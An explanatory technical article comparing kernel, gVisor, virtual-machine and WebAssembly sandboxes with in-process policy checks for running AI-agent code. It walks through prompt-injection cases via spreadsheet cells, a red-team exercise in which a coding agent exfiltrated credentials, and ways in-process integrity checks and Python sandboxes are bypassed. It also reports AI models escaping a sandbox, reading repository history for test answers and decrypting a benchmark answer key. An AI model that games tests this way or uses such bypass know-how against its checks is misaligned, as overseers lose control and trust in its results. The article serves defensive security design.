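# Kernel and Virtual-Machine Sandboxes versus In-Process Checks for Running AI Agent Code

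## Agent code and the boundaries that can contain it

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that acts on its output, for example by searching the web, editing files or running commands. Many agents also write programs and run them, often within seconds and before anyone has read the code. A sandbox is an environment that limits what such a program can reach. Some sandboxes rely on the kernel, the core program of an operating system, or on a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel. Other defences check the program's behaviour from inside it as it runs. How much a defence can stop depends largely on how much it shares with the code it is meant to confine.

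### From a request to a system call

Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet and asks for a summary. The model produces only text, so it cannot open the file. It writes a short Python script and a command to run it, and the software around the model executes that command on a real machine. In the hosted service described in Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, the script runs in a Linux container, a group of processes with a restricted view of the system. The container has one processor, 5 GiB of memory and no internet access, and it includes pandas and openpyxl, the usual Python libraries for spreadsheets. The software sends the script's printed output and any error message back to the model, which then writes its summary or tries again. In OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, a model can likewise keep rewriting and rerunning failed code until it works. One request may therefore produce several scripts,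 and the user may never look at any of them.

The command starts a process, a running copy of a program with its own region of memory that other processes normally cannot read or write. Here the program is the Python interpreter. According to the Python documentation's *Glossary*, the standard interpreter, CPython, compiles source code into bytecode, an internal set of simple instructions, and then executes the machine code that corresponds to each instruction. The interpreter, the bytecode, the libraries and the contents of the spreadsheet are all in the same process memory. Nothing within that memory isolates the script from the libraries it uses or from any security check loaded alongside them.

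When the script reaches the line that opens the file, it calls Python's `open()` function through a few layers of library code. Python can't operate the disk itself, because the processor lets only the kernel do that. The process has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The Linux manual page *syscalls(2)* describes the system call as the fundamental interface between an application and the kernel. Programs usually make system calls through a thin wrapper function in the C library, which copies the arguments into the right processor registers and triggers the call. The call to open a file is typically `openat`. The kernel looks up the path, checks whether the user account has permission, and returns a number that stands for the open file. A later `read` call fetches the contents.

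Until a script makes a system call, it can only change its own memory. It needs a system call to open or delete a file, contact a server or start another program. Many defences restrict system calls because those limits apply to every script, however its Python is written.

### Why the script counts as untrusted

Untrusted code is code whose behaviour the operator cannot reliably predict, whether or not the model that wrote it is malicious. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, in which the company's engineers describe what worked and what failed in containing its own agents, divides the risks into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers.

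User misuse includes carelessness as well as malice. A user may ask the agent to bypass a check they find annoying, or to run a destructive command they don't understand.

Model misbehaviour is harmful action that nobody requested, such as a script that saves its summary over the original spreadsheet. More capable models make fewer of these obvious errors, but Anthropic finds them better at discovering unexpected routes to a goal, including routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Its engineers have seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, search a code repository's history for the answers to a coding test, and work out which benchmark they were taking so they could decrypt its answer key. A containment plan designed only for outside attackers would miss these behaviours.

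External attackers can attack the software around the agent by conventional means, and they can also use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content that the model will read. When a user asks an assistant to work on a spreadsheet, the model receives the request and the spreadsheet's text as one stream of text. If a cell tells the assistant to collect the other files in the folder and send them somewhere, the model may write a script that does so. The attacker then has a program of their choosing on the machine without needing direct access to it.

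Spreadsheets can realistically carry prompt injections. *AI in Excel and Google Sheets prompt injection and data exfiltration risks*, by the security company PromptArmor, points out that the older protections against macros (small programs inside office documents) don't apply, because the dangerous content is plain text in a cell. PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* reports that a spreadsheet agent made by the finance firm Ramp could insert formulas that made external network requests without the user's approval, which could leak data. Ramp's security team indicated that it had resolved the issue on March 16, 2026. A sandbox around Python scripts alone would not have covered this case, because the requests came from a formula.

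Could better models simply learn to ignore planted instructions? Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that training can finish the job. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* argues that current fixes try to lay a distinction between instructions and data over a technology that has no such distinction in it. The agency would rather treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that an attacker can coerce into using its powers for the attacker's benefit. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency's view that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. (SQL injection is an older attack in which a database executes typed-in data as a command. Programmers can shut it out by keeping the two apart.)

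Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 on a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks from the security company Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, and around 5–6% of the time when they had 100 attempts and could adjust after each failure. These rates are good for a model but too high for it to be the only defence, since an attacker who can edit a shared spreadsheet may get to try many times.

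The three sources of risk can also overlap. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher phished an employee into pasting a harmless-looking prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt's setup steps included a request to read the employee's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. The attacker was external, but a legitimate user entered the prompt, so there was no anomaly for the model to detect. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the theft, through a file boundary that kept the credentials out of reach and an egress control, a rule enforced outside the sandbox that limits where the sandbox can send network traffic.

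Human review does not solve the problem either. Users of Claude Code approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and they paid less attention to each prompt as the number grew. Some of those approvals were surely correct, so the figure does not measure mistakes, but it suggests that users will not reliably catch one bad script among many good ones through permission prompts.

A confused model, a careless user and a planted cell all produce a process that issues system calls with whatever access the operator gave it. A boundary that limits what the script can reach therefore doesn't depend on identifying the cause, while one that relies on the script's intentions has to judge them correctly every time.

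### Where a limit can go

The closest place to put a limit on an agent's script is inside the process that runs it. A developer might replace Python's `open()` with a version that first consults a policy engine, software that allows or denies requested actions according to written rules. To detect tampering, the developer might add bytecode hashing, which compares a fingerprint of the function's bytecode with a recorded value. Such a check shares its memory, interpreter and user account with the script. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) also notes that ordinary programs that control access to kernel resources have to keep their own record of the system's state, which can be wrong or go out of date between the check and the action.

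The next place for a boundary is the host kernel, the kernel of the physical or cloud machine on which everything runs. It already handles every system call, and a process cannot normally write to the kernel's memory. Linux offers three mechanisms that are often used together, and each limits the script in a different way.

Namespaces determine what a process can see. According to the Linux manual page *namespaces(7)*, a namespace wraps a global resource so that the processes inside appear to have their own isolated copy. The eight types cover resources such as mounted file systems, process numbers, network devices and user identities. A script in its own mount namespace can have a file tree that omits the rest of the machine, and a script in a network namespace with no outside connection has no route to the internet. Namespaces make a container look like a separate computer. Salaün, who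 wrote the kernel's documentation for Landlock, cautions that they were a poor fit for access control from the start, because they lack fine-grained restrictions and their complexity can cause security problems when untrusted processes can manipulate them. On Linux, an unprivileged process can create a new user namespace and hold every administrative capability inside it, which exposes more kernel code to the script.

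Seccomp restricts which system calls a process may make. The process, or the program that launches it, gives the kernel a small filter, which the kernel runs on each call before carrying it out. The filter checks the call's number and arguments, then returns an action, such as allowing the call, refusing it with an error or killing the process. Child processes inherit the filter. The filter deliberately cannot follow pointers, which are arguments that give the address of data in memory, because a script could change the data after the filter had approved it. File paths are passed as pointers, so seccomp can block `openat` entirely but cannot block it for just one folder. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a tool for people who build sandboxes.

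Landlock covers much of what seccomp leaves open, because its rules refer to actual files and network ports. Before starting a script, a launcher can limit the process to reading and executing files under `/usr` and writing under one temporary folder, and forbid it to open connections. Once the rules are in force, the process and its children can add stricter ones but cannot remove any. Landlock needs no administrator rights, so it is useful for agents on a developer's own machine. The available rules depend on the age of the kernel. Limits on TCP ports need version 4 of Landlock's interface, and limits on UDP need version 10. Salaün recommends that applications drop whatever the running kernel does not support and enforce the rest, which is sensible for software that must run on unknown machines. But an operator who expects hostile code should check the version first, since the same launcher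 enforces less on an older kernel and may give little sign of it.

Unlike an in-process check, all three mechanisms are out of the script's reach. They share the host kernel with the script, and that kernel both enforces the rules and carries out every call the rules permit.

A substitute kernel removes some of that sharing. gVisor, for instance, handles a container's system calls with its own kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, so the script no longer calls the host kernel directly. To attack the host kernel, the script would first have to exploit a flaw in gVisor's kernel, then work through that kernel's limited access to the host kernel.

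A virtual machine goes further and gives the script a complete guest kernel. The hypervisor, software that uses special processor features to run virtual machines and keep them apart, separates that kernel from the host. Kata Containers runs each container, or group of containers, in a small virtual machine. The script and the host still share the physical hardware, the hypervisor and the code that imitates devices such as disks and network cards. A flaw in the hypervisor or the device code can undo the separation, so Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns that virtual machines are not automatically more secure than gVisor.

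Product names don't reliably indicate which of these boundaries an operator is getting. OpenAI uses the word "container" for what it describes as a fully sandboxed virtual machine. In the claude.ai chat product, Claude also runs code in a container, but Anthropic puts gVisor underneath it. An ordinary container has neither a virtual machine nor gVisor.

### What every ordinary container shares

From the inside, an ordinary container looks like a separate machine, where the script has its own files, process list and network and may appear to be the administrator. Resource limits called control groups keep the script from using up all the memory or starting thousands of processes. Docker, the usual container tool, also applies a seccomp filter by default, which blocks about 44 system calls by Anthropic's count.

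But when the script calls `openat`, the call goes to the same kernel that serves the host and every other container on the machine. The engineering blog post *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (shayon.dev, 2026) estimates that Linux exposes about 340 system calls, backed by tens of millions of lines of C, a language that leaves memory safety to the programmer. Docker's default filter allows about 300 of these calls, so it blocks roughly one in eight, and the rest still reach the same kernel code. The containers also share the kernel's working data, including its network stack, file caches and memory allocators, so a bug in how the kernel parses a malformed network packet affects all of them.

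Namespaces can't contain a script that has exploited such a bug, because they are records that the kernel keeps and enforces, and code that controls the kernel can disregard them. This is an escape, in which untrusted code gains access outside its sandbox, here to both the host and the neighbouring containers. The attack surface, meaning all the interfaces and code that the script can reach and might exploit, is in effect most of the Linux kernel.

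The shayon.dev post backs its warning about containers with four real vulnerabilities, one from January 2024 and three from 2025. All four were in runc, the program that sets containers up. In the 2024 case, runc left a file descriptor (the number that stands for an open file) available to the container, and a script inside could use it to reach the host's file system while the namespaces stayed intact. These vulnerabilities are good evidence that containers fail in practice, but they don't show much about how often attackers break the shared kernel, because the weakness was in the set-up software.

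Ordinary containers are still a reasonable way to keep reviewed programs from interfering with each other, and Anthropic accepts a shared kernel for some uses, such as a single developer working on their own machine. The risk is greater when the code is untrusted and the machine holds other customers' data or valuable credentials. An operator who runs agent scripts in ordinary containers is trusting that no part of the host kernel the scripts can reach has an exploitable bug. With gVisor or a virtual machine, the operator trusts different software. Before comparing products, the operator needs to decide which boundary must hold if the script is hostile.

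## Checking code from inside its own process

An in-process check is the easiest of these defences to add, because it needs no special kernel, virtual machine or administrator rights. A developer installs a library and routes the agent's actions through it. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source project released in April 2026, is a good example because Microsoft has documented both the checks and many of their limits.

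The toolkit's main component is a policy engine, which checks each of the model's requests to use a tool (a function that the surrounding software offers it). Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* suggests thinking of the engine as "the kernel for AI agents". In an example from *Agent Governance Toolkit* (mosiddi, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Linux and open-source blog, an agent asks to run `delete_user_record`. The rules forbid the agent from writing data, limit it to 100 calls a minute, and require two human approvals for any action whose name begins with `delete_`.

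Unlike a real kernel, which has its own protected memory, this engine is ordinary Python code, usually running in the agent's own process, so anyone who can alter it can switch off the rules. Microsoft's *Tutorial 18 — Compliance Verification & Attestation* gives the example of changing `PolicyEngine.evaluate()` to always return "allow", which would reduce an operator's policies to "decoration". The toolkit includes an IntegrityVerifier component to detect such changes.

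### How the IntegrityVerifier works

The operator starts with an installation they believe to be sound and has the verifier generate a manifest for later comparison. The manifest contains a SHA-256 hash of the source file of each of 15 modules, which handle such things as policies, audit logs, agent identities and trust records. SHA-256 turns any input into a 256-bit number. Changing one character of the input gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that produce the same number.

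The verifier also hashes the bytecode of four functions that Microsoft treats as critical. These functions evaluate policies, settle conflicts between policies, add entries to the audit log, and decide whether an agent's trust card is verified. All the hashes go into a file called `integrity.json`, which Microsoft suggests committing to the code repository or storing with the build.

The operator later runs the verifier again with that manifest, either in a deployment pipeline or while the agent is running. The verifier recomputes the hashes and lists any that differ. If none differ, it reports 15 of 15 files and 4 of 4 functions.

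The file hashes and the function hashes cover different copies of the code. Python reads a source file once, compiles it, and then runs the compiled version in memory, so a later edit to the file changes the file hash without changing the running program. File hashes can't detect a function replaced in memory. Microsoft added bytecode hashes to detect this, but only for four functions. One of the tutorial's sample reports shows the mismatch a later file edit would cause, with a changed hash for the policy module's file while all four functions pass. An edit to the file outside those functions would produce the same report.

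The list of 15 modules omits the verifier's own module, `agent_compliance.integrity`. It also omits `agent_os.policies`, which supplies the policy evaluator in the minimal set-up that Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* recommends for simple cases. An operator who uses that set-up should check that the verifier hashes the code that makes the decisions.

Without a manifest, the verifier only confirms that it can import the modules and find their source files. It skips every hash comparison and still reports a pass. Microsoft reasonably describes this mode as a quick test that the software is installed. But if the tutorial's sample pipeline finds no `integrity.json`, it prints a warning, records the current state as the new baseline and marks the integrity step as passed. An installation that was already faulty on the first run would then become the baseline for every later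 run. The toolkit's command-line version is safer because it returns an error if the operator names a manifest that does not exist.

The toolkit also awards a compliance grade, which is easy to mistake for an integrity check. In its basic mode, the `agt verify` command tries to import ten components, one for each risk on a list by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. It awards an A if at least 90% are present. An A shows that the software is installed, but not whether any rule is in force. A separate evidence mode examines a record of the loaded policies, registered tools and audit settings. This mode can expose a configuration mistake, but it offers little protection from code that controls the deployment, because the deployment produces the record.

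### What a bytecode hash measures

Microsoft describes the function hashes as covering "the actual compiled code that runs". The tutorial does not specify which bytes of a compiled function go into the hash, and the choice matters because Python stores a function in several pieces. A short example shows why:

```python
RATE = 0.2

def charge(x):
    return x * RATE
```

Calling `charge(100)` returns 20. CPython compiles the function body into a few instructions that load `x`, look up the global variable `RATE`, multiply the two and return the result. None of them contains the value of `RATE`, 0.2. If another part of the program sets `RATE` to 0.5, `charge(100)` returns 50, but the instructions are the same bytes and so have the same hash.

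A hash of the instruction bytes alone would leave out most of what determines the function's result:

| What affects the result | Where CPython keeps it | Covered by a hash of the instructions alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence of operations | The instruction bytes, `co_code` | Yes |
| A number typed into the function, such as the 0.2 in `x * 0.2` | A list of constants, `co_consts` | Usually not |
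| The name of the global variable | A list of names, `co_names` | No |
| The current value of `RATE` | The module's dictionary of variables | No |
| The behaviour of any function it calls | That function's own code and data | No |

A more careful verifier can hash the constants and names too. It cannot hash every global variable, because programs change their variables in normal use and the verifier would keep raising false alarms. Bytecode also differs between Python versions, so an operator who upgrades the interpreter has to generate a new manifest even if the toolkit hasn't changed.

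Even the instruction bytes are indirect evidence of the code in memory. Since version 3.11, CPython has rewritten some instructions in memory to speed up functions that run often. Reading `co_code` returns a copy with those rewrites undone. This keeps the hash stable, but the verifier is hashing a copy that the interpreter reconstructs, which may differ from the bytes in memory.

The toolkit has its own equivalent of `RATE`. According to mosiddi, all its policy rules, detection patterns and sensitivity thresholds are in separate configuration files, which operators must review and adapt. The tutorial's manifest covers source files and four functions, so someone could change a rule from "deny" to "allow" in a configuration file, and `PolicyEngine.evaluate()` would return the opposite result while every recorded hash still matched. An operator can reduce this gap by hashing the policy files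 as well, but that doesn't check the rules already loaded into memory, which are the ones the process uses.

Microsoft acknowledges the same principle for its audit log. Its *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* lists optional fields that version 1.0 leaves out of each log entry's hash, including who approved an action and which policy version applied. Someone can alter those fields without invalidating the hash, so Microsoft forbids implementers from relying on them to detect tampering. It plans to include them in the hash in version 1.1.

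### Interpreter hooking

A running Python program can change almost any part of itself. A module keeps its functions in an ordinary dictionary, so any code in the process can assign a different function to an existing name. Replacing a function this way is a common form of interpreter hooking, which means changing or intercepting what an interpreter does at run time.

Most hooking is routine. A debugger registers a function that the interpreter calls at each new line, so that the programmer can pause there. A profiler hooks function calls to measure how long each takes. A test suite may temporarily replace the function that charges a credit card with a mock, which records the call without charging the card. The toolkit's own adapters attach to the callbacks and other extension points of agent frameworks. Removing hooks from Python would break a lot of useful software, and the interpreter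 has no way to distinguish harmless hooks from malicious ones.

A security check in the same process can therefore guarantee little about code with the same freedom. One weakness is data the hash doesn't cover, as in the `RATE` example. Even a hash that covered everything would leave a gap between when the verifier inspects the code and when the policy engine runs it. A function can be intact at 9:00, when the verifier runs, and different at 9:01, when the agent sends a request to delete a record. Checking before every call shortens the gap but doesn't close it, because other threads in the process can run between the check and the call.

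The verifier also depends on the interpreter. It uses Python functions to read files, compute hashes and compare the results, and those functions can be replaced as easily as the ones it is checking. If the interpreter returns wrong information, the verifier will reach a wrong conclusion even if its own procedure is correct. Adding a second verifier to check the first doesn't help, because it would depend on the same interpreter.

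The script can also change the manifest, `integrity.json`, if the account that runs the script can write to that file. The manifest shown in Microsoft's tutorial is an ordinary JSON file whose protection depends on where the operator keeps it, although the tutorial calls the manifests "tamper-proof". Read-only storage solves this problem, as does a digital signature whose private key is on another machine, but neither protects the program that reads the manifest.

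Python-level checks can't control native code. Libraries such as pandas contain machine code compiled from C and similar languages, and Python programs can load more of it. This code can read and write the process's memory directly, without going through Python's functions or its rules about objects. A bug in a native library can therefore corrupt a check's data even if nobody intended harm.

Moving the hash check into the kernel would put it beyond the script's reach. Linux can do this with Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE), which checks the integrity of code against a policy before allowing it to run. However, *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, states that IPE cannot verify machine code that a program generates in memory, as just-in-time compilers do. A more basic problem is that any hash check needs a known good version for comparison, and none exists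 for a script that a model has just written. Hash checks can therefore protect the toolkit's code from change, but they can't establish whether the agent's code is safe.

### Audit hooks

Python's audit hooks, built in since version 3.8, look better suited to the job. An audit hook is a function that the interpreter calls when a program performs certain operations, such as opening a file, importing a module, starting another program or connecting to a server. When the spreadsheet script from the previous section opens its file, the hook receives the event name `open`, the path and the mode. It can log the event or raise an error that stops the operation. Python has no function for removing a hook once it is in place.

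Python's audit hooks are an improvement on replacing `open()` by hand, because the events come from inside the interpreter and cover many routes to the same operation. But the documentation for `sys.addaudithook` warns that the hooks are meant for collecting information and are not suitable for building a sandbox, since malicious code can trivially disable or bypass hooks added from Python. It says that security-sensitive hooks should at least be added through the C interface before the interpreter starts, and recommends removing or closely monitoring any module that can modify arbitrary memory.

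Steve Dower, who proposed audit hooks in *PEP 578* (2018), gave a broader reason. Developers had tried many times to sandbox CPython and had always failed, because a sandbox must deny untrusted code the same features that Python needs for its own work. For example, an interpreter that could not compile text into bytecode could not import an ordinary source file. (Restricted interpreters and WebAssembly, which the next section covers, try to avoid this by starting with fewer abilities.) Dower wanted audit hooks to make suspicious activity visible to defenders. A log of unexpected `open` events is useful for that, provided that it leaves the process quickly and nobody treats a lack of events as proof that nothing happened.

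### The reference-monitor test

In-process checks can be judged against three requirements that James P. Anderson set out in 1972 in the *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. He wrote it for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even though some of them might write hostile programs. Anderson proposed a "reference monitor" that would check every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program. The system must always invoke the mechanism that implements this monitor, programs must be unable to tamper with the mechanism, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

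An agent's script that runs in the same Python process as the policy engine can change the engine's memory, so the engine is not tamper-proof. The script can also bypass the engine by opening a file through any library that makes system calls, without making a tool call that the engine would check. The engine's own code may be small enough to review, but its decisions are reliable only if the interpreter and every native library in the process behave correctly, and CPython alone contains hundreds of thousands of lines of C.

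Many agents instead start the script as a separate process, which protects the engine's memory but leaves the engine very little to examine. The engine receives one request, to run a Python program, and everything the program does afterwards goes to the kernel as system calls. Microsoft's *OWASP COMPLIANCE* lists a tool, `verify_code_safety`, that checks generated code before it runs. Such a tool can catch familiar dangerous patterns, but no scanner can determine in general what a program will do, partly because that may depend on data the program has not yet read. If the script and the engine share a user account, the script may also be able to edit the engine's policy files.

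A processor-enforced boundary meets the first two requirements much better. On the x86 processors in most servers, ordinary programs run at a low privilege level, ring 3, and the kernel runs at ring 0. Memory tables mark the kernel's memory as off limits to ring 3. If a program tries to write there, or to change the tables, the processor stops the instruction and passes control to the kernel. A system call raises the privilege level only while jumping to an address the kernel set in advance. Whatever the script writes into its own memory, it cannot skip that entry point or rewrite the code behind it. This holds for Python, native libraries and machine code that the script generates as it runs.

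Linux does badly on Anderson's third requirement, because nobody can fully analyse a kernel of that size or rule out exploitable bugs in it. Hardware can also fail. Meltdown, a flaw disclosed in January 2018, let ordinary programs read kernel memory on many Intel processors. Neither design therefore meets all of Anderson's requirements. The case for isolation is that code needs a bug to escape a kernel boundary, and the kernel's developers can fix that bug. By contrast, code can interfere with a check in its own process using only the access the process already gives it, which no patch to the check can remove. gVisor and virtual machines address the third requirement by reducing the amount of host code that a script can reach directly.

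Microsoft's toolkit describes its agent controls in terms of processor privilege but enforces them in software. mosiddi describes four "execution rings", in which a trust score of 900 or more admits an agent to ring 0 and a score below 400 confines it to ring 3. mosiddi compares a blocked request to the processor stopping a program that touches kernel memory. Microsoft's *Architecture* explains that the kernel vocabulary is a metaphor and that "the enforcement boundary is the Python interpreter", as it is for other Python agent frameworks. mosiddi puts new agents in ring 3, while *Architecture* gives them a default score of 500, which would place them in ring 2 by mosiddi's thresholds. Organisations can configure the thresholds, so an operator should check the values in their own installation.

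### When an agent can only call fixed tools

The argument for isolation assumes that the agent can run arbitrary instructions, but many agents can't. A customer-service agent might have two tools, `look_up_order` and `issue_refund`. The model writes the name of a tool and values such as an order number, and fixed software reads that text as data and calls a function that developers have written and reviewed. A prompt injection could lead the model to request an improper refund, but it could not replace `PolicyEngine.evaluate()`, because neither tool can do that.

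In these conditions an in-process policy engine comes close to passing Anderson's test. If every request goes through one piece of software, that software can call the engine each time. The agent cannot change the engine, and the developers have a modest amount of code to review. Online banks use the same arrangement when a server checks, in its own process, that a customer owns the account they want to view. A sandbox would still limit the damage from a bug in one of the tools, but the policy check no longer depends on the sandbox.

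The tools must be as fixed as they seem. A database query is a small program, so a tool that accepts queries lets the agent supply programs. One of mosiddi's examples is a query that deletes every user created before the current moment. Similarly, in the Ramp case, a feature for writing spreadsheet cells also allowed network requests through formulas. A tool that can save files in a folder from which the application loads code lets the agent run its own code later. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* also warns that registering a tool under an unexpected name can bypass rules that identify tools by name. Its remedy is strict mode, which denies anything that a rule does not expressly allow.

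Strict mode also blocks tools named `run_shell`, `execute_command` and `eval`, all of which would let a model run code. This makes an agent safer, and an operator whose agent only handles refunds should accept the restriction. But an agent that analyses spreadsheets by writing Python can't do its job without running code, so it needs a boundary around that code regardless of what the policy engine does.

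Even if the tools were perfectly fixed, an agent could still cause harm by combining permitted actions. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a database and send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. It could read the customer list and post it in a public channel, and the toolkit would approve both steps because it evaluates each action separately. Isolation would not prevent this either, since the sandbox has to allow both connections for the agent to do its legitimate work. Microsoft is developing policies that cover sequences of actions. Until those exist, the surest remedy is to avoid giving one agent both tools.

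### What in-process checks are good for

A policy engine has information that a kernel lacks. When an agent asks to delete user 12345, the engine receives the name of the action, the user's ID and the agent's identity. The kernel receives a request to send some bytes, probably encrypted, over a connection to a database. It can block the connection, but it can't allow reads and refuse deletions, or hold one deletion until two managers have approved it. Checks on refunds, customer records or who may approve what have to run where the meaning of the request is still available.

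The toolkit supplements its rules with a classifier that tries to recognise dangerous intentions "regardless of phrasing", in mosiddi's words. A rule that forbids `delete_user_record` gives the same answer every time, but a classifier has to generalise from wording, so it can miss a harmful request or block a harmless one. Microsoft tests the toolkit's enforcement on 30 scenarios and cautions that the results are specific to that suite. An operator with a few actions that must never happen is better off naming them in explicit rules and using the classifier as an additional alarm.

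Bytecode and file hashes are also useful, mostly for detecting changes by people who are not trying to evade them. An upgrade may replace 14 of the 15 modules and fail on the last. A developer may make `evaluate()` return "allow" while debugging and forget to change it back, or a test mock may stay active in a live service. An intruder who knows little about the system may edit a policy module on disk without realising that a manifest exists. The verifier can catch all of these if it hashes the affected code. The file comparison is more trustworthy when a separate process runs it before the agent starts, using a manifest that the agent's account cannot change. Checking functions in memory requires access to the running process, so the in-memory check remains a test for accidents and clumsy tampering.

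The policy engine's protection also depends on its configuration. If an operator loads no policies, the toolkit allows every action by default, although it denies an action if an error occurs during evaluation. Microsoft describes a developer who adds the toolkit to an agent, forgets the policy files, and sees a dashboard that shows the agent as "governed". Permissive mode can mislead an operator in the same way if they don't realise what it permits. Periculo, an outside security group, identified these gaps. Microsoft recommends using strict mode in production and running `agt doctor` and `agt audit` to confirm which rules are in effect. These mistakes can happen without an attacker, and a hash check would not detect them because the code is exactly as Microsoft shipped it.

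Microsoft classes the toolkit as application-layer middleware, not kernel or hardware isolation. It recommends filtering the model's inputs and outputs, then applying the toolkit, then validating in the application itself, with containers, network rules and access controls underneath to catch escape attempts. The compliance page is easier to misread because it marks unexpected code execution as "covered" by the execution rings, and the advice to add the layered defences before using the toolkit in production appears only in a general note.

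For high-security deployments, Microsoft advises running each agent in its own container with the governance software inside, and names Docker, gVisor and Kata Containers as options for isolation. The container protects the host and the other agents, but the policy engine inside it is still exposed to any code the agent runs there. mosiddi also describes putting the engine in a second container next to the agent's, which separates their memory.

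## Confining code with the language runtime

The checks in the previous section monitor code that could otherwise do anything its process can do. A language runtime, the software that executes programs in a particular language, can instead give a program no way to refer to a file, a network connection or the policy engine. The program and the policy engine may still share a process, but the program can't replace a function it can't reach. This works better when the runtime starts with almost no abilities and the operator adds the few a program needs, as with WebAssembly and some small interpreters. Developers have also tried to remove abilities from Python and Java, with poor results.

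### Taking abilities away from Python and Java

A sandbox called pysandbox, released in 2010, ran untrusted code inside ordinary CPython and tried to hide sensitive functions such as the real `open()`. Its developer explained in *The pysandbox project is broken* (Stinner, 2013) why the project failed after three years of work. Three months after the release, someone found that a script could edit the dictionary that holds Python's built-in functions, and so tamper with the functions the sandbox itself used. Stinner blocked the usual ways of changing a dictionary, but a script could still change one by calling its initialisation method.

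In a 2013 security challenge, attackers found two more holes in less than a day. One used `compile()`, Python's built-in compiler, which seems unrelated to reading files. When Python reports a syntax error, it prints the faulty line, and a script could use this to see lines from files it had no permission to open. The other used the record Python keeps of which functions were running when an error occurred. A script could follow that record back to the trusted code that called it and reach that code's variables.

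Stinner fixed both holes but took the `compile()` flaw as proof that a sandbox inside CPython could not work. Reviewers would have to examine the whole core of the interpreter. The protections also stopped scripts from deleting dictionary entries and the host from passing them ordinary objects, so Stinner considered pysandbox impractical for anything more complex than `1+(2*3)`. Stinner advised putting the whole Python process in an external sandbox. Coghlan (2013) replied on the same mailing list that even Lua, a much smaller language, is hard to secure within a process.

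RestrictedPython has a narrower aim and is still in active development. It suits web publishing systems whose users want to add small scripts. It replaces `compile()` with a version that accepts only a safe subset of Python. The developer then chooses which built-in functions a script may use, and can add guards that run whenever the script reads an attribute or imports a module. RestrictedPython's maintainers state that it "is not a sandbox system or a secured environment". They also warn in the documentation that the restricted compiler is not enough alone, because scripts can still call libraries. The developer has to judge which libraries are safe to expose, which is difficult. For example, someone might expose pandas for its arithmetic on tables and forget that its `read_csv` function can open files and web addresses.

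Java's designers built a similar idea into the platform from its first release. The Security Manager could give each piece of code different permissions, and its main use was to confine applets, small programs that web pages loaded into the browser. Over 1,000 library methods had to check permissions with it before accessing a resource, and a missing check could let hostile code through. Over 1,200 had to raise their own privileges, sometimes for surprising reasons, and a missing privilege could break a harmless program. For example, `LocalDateTime.now()`, which returns the current time, has to read a time-zone file even if the program calling it isn't allowed to read files.

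*JEP 486* (Mullan and Buckley, 2024) sets out the plan to disable the Security Manager permanently in Java 24. Its main argument is that Java's library developers had to review every change to the many methods involved, although very few applications turned the feature on and most of those granted their code every permission. JEP 486 is therefore weaker evidence than pysandbox that such a sandbox can't confine code, but it does show how much work it takes to maintain one. Mullan and Buckley recommend confining Java programs from outside, with containers, hypervisors or operating-system mechanisms such as seccomp.

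A large runtime is hard to restrict because it has many routes to the same object. A program may be able to reach a file through `open()`, an error report, a time-zone lookup or a data library. Anyone restricting the runtime has to find and guard every route, while other developers keep adding new ones for good reasons.

### How WebAssembly confines a program

WebAssembly, or Wasm, is a compact instruction format that compilers can produce from C, Rust and other languages. Browsers run it, and so do stand-alone runtimes such as Wasmtime. WebAssembly's *Security* and Wasmtime's *Security* describe how a runtime confines a compiled program, called a module:

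1. Before running the module, the runtime checks its code. The module must declare all its functions and everything it wants to import, and it cannot change its code afterwards.
2. The runtime gives the module a block of memory, which the module sees as an array of bytes numbered from zero. A pointer in the original C program becomes a position in this array.
3. The runtime stops any access outside the array. If the array is 65,536 bytes long and the module asks for byte 70,000, the module halts with an error. No position in the array refers to the host's memory.
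4. The module can call only the functions it has declared or imported. The runtime keeps the return addresses, which determine where execution continues after each call, out of the module's reach.
5. To affect anything outside its memory, the module has to call an imported function that the host supplies. It has no instruction for making a system call.

An operator can run the spreadsheet script on CPython compiled to Wasm and give it access to one folder. When the script calls `open()`, the interpreter calls an imported function from WASI, a standard set of functions for using files, clocks and other system resources. Wasmtime looks for the path inside the approved folder and, if it finds the file, makes the system call itself. If the operator doesn't approve a folder, the script can't open any files.

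This design answers most of the objections to in-process checks. Native libraries compiled into the module obey the same limits as the rest of its code, and a script can rewrite every function in its own interpreter without changing anything in the host. The design meets two requirements of Anderson's reference-monitor test, because the host's functions handle every outside request and the script cannot tamper with them. The test also requires that the enforcement code can be fully reviewed, and it is unclear whether anyone can do that for the runtime.

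However, the boundary surrounds the module as a whole. Inside the module, a bug can still let one piece of data overwrite another, and a policy engine loaded into the same Python interpreter as the script is as exposed as before. The engine should therefore run in the host, and the module should call it through an imported function.

### V8 isolates

V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, runs both JavaScript and Wasm. It can divide one process into many isolates, each with its own memory for objects, and prevents code in one isolate from reading another's memory. Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' code, relies on isolates to run code from thousands of customers on each machine. According to Cloudflare, an isolate starts about a hundred times faster than a Node.js process in a container or virtual machine. Giving every customer a separate process could multiply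 processor use by ten.

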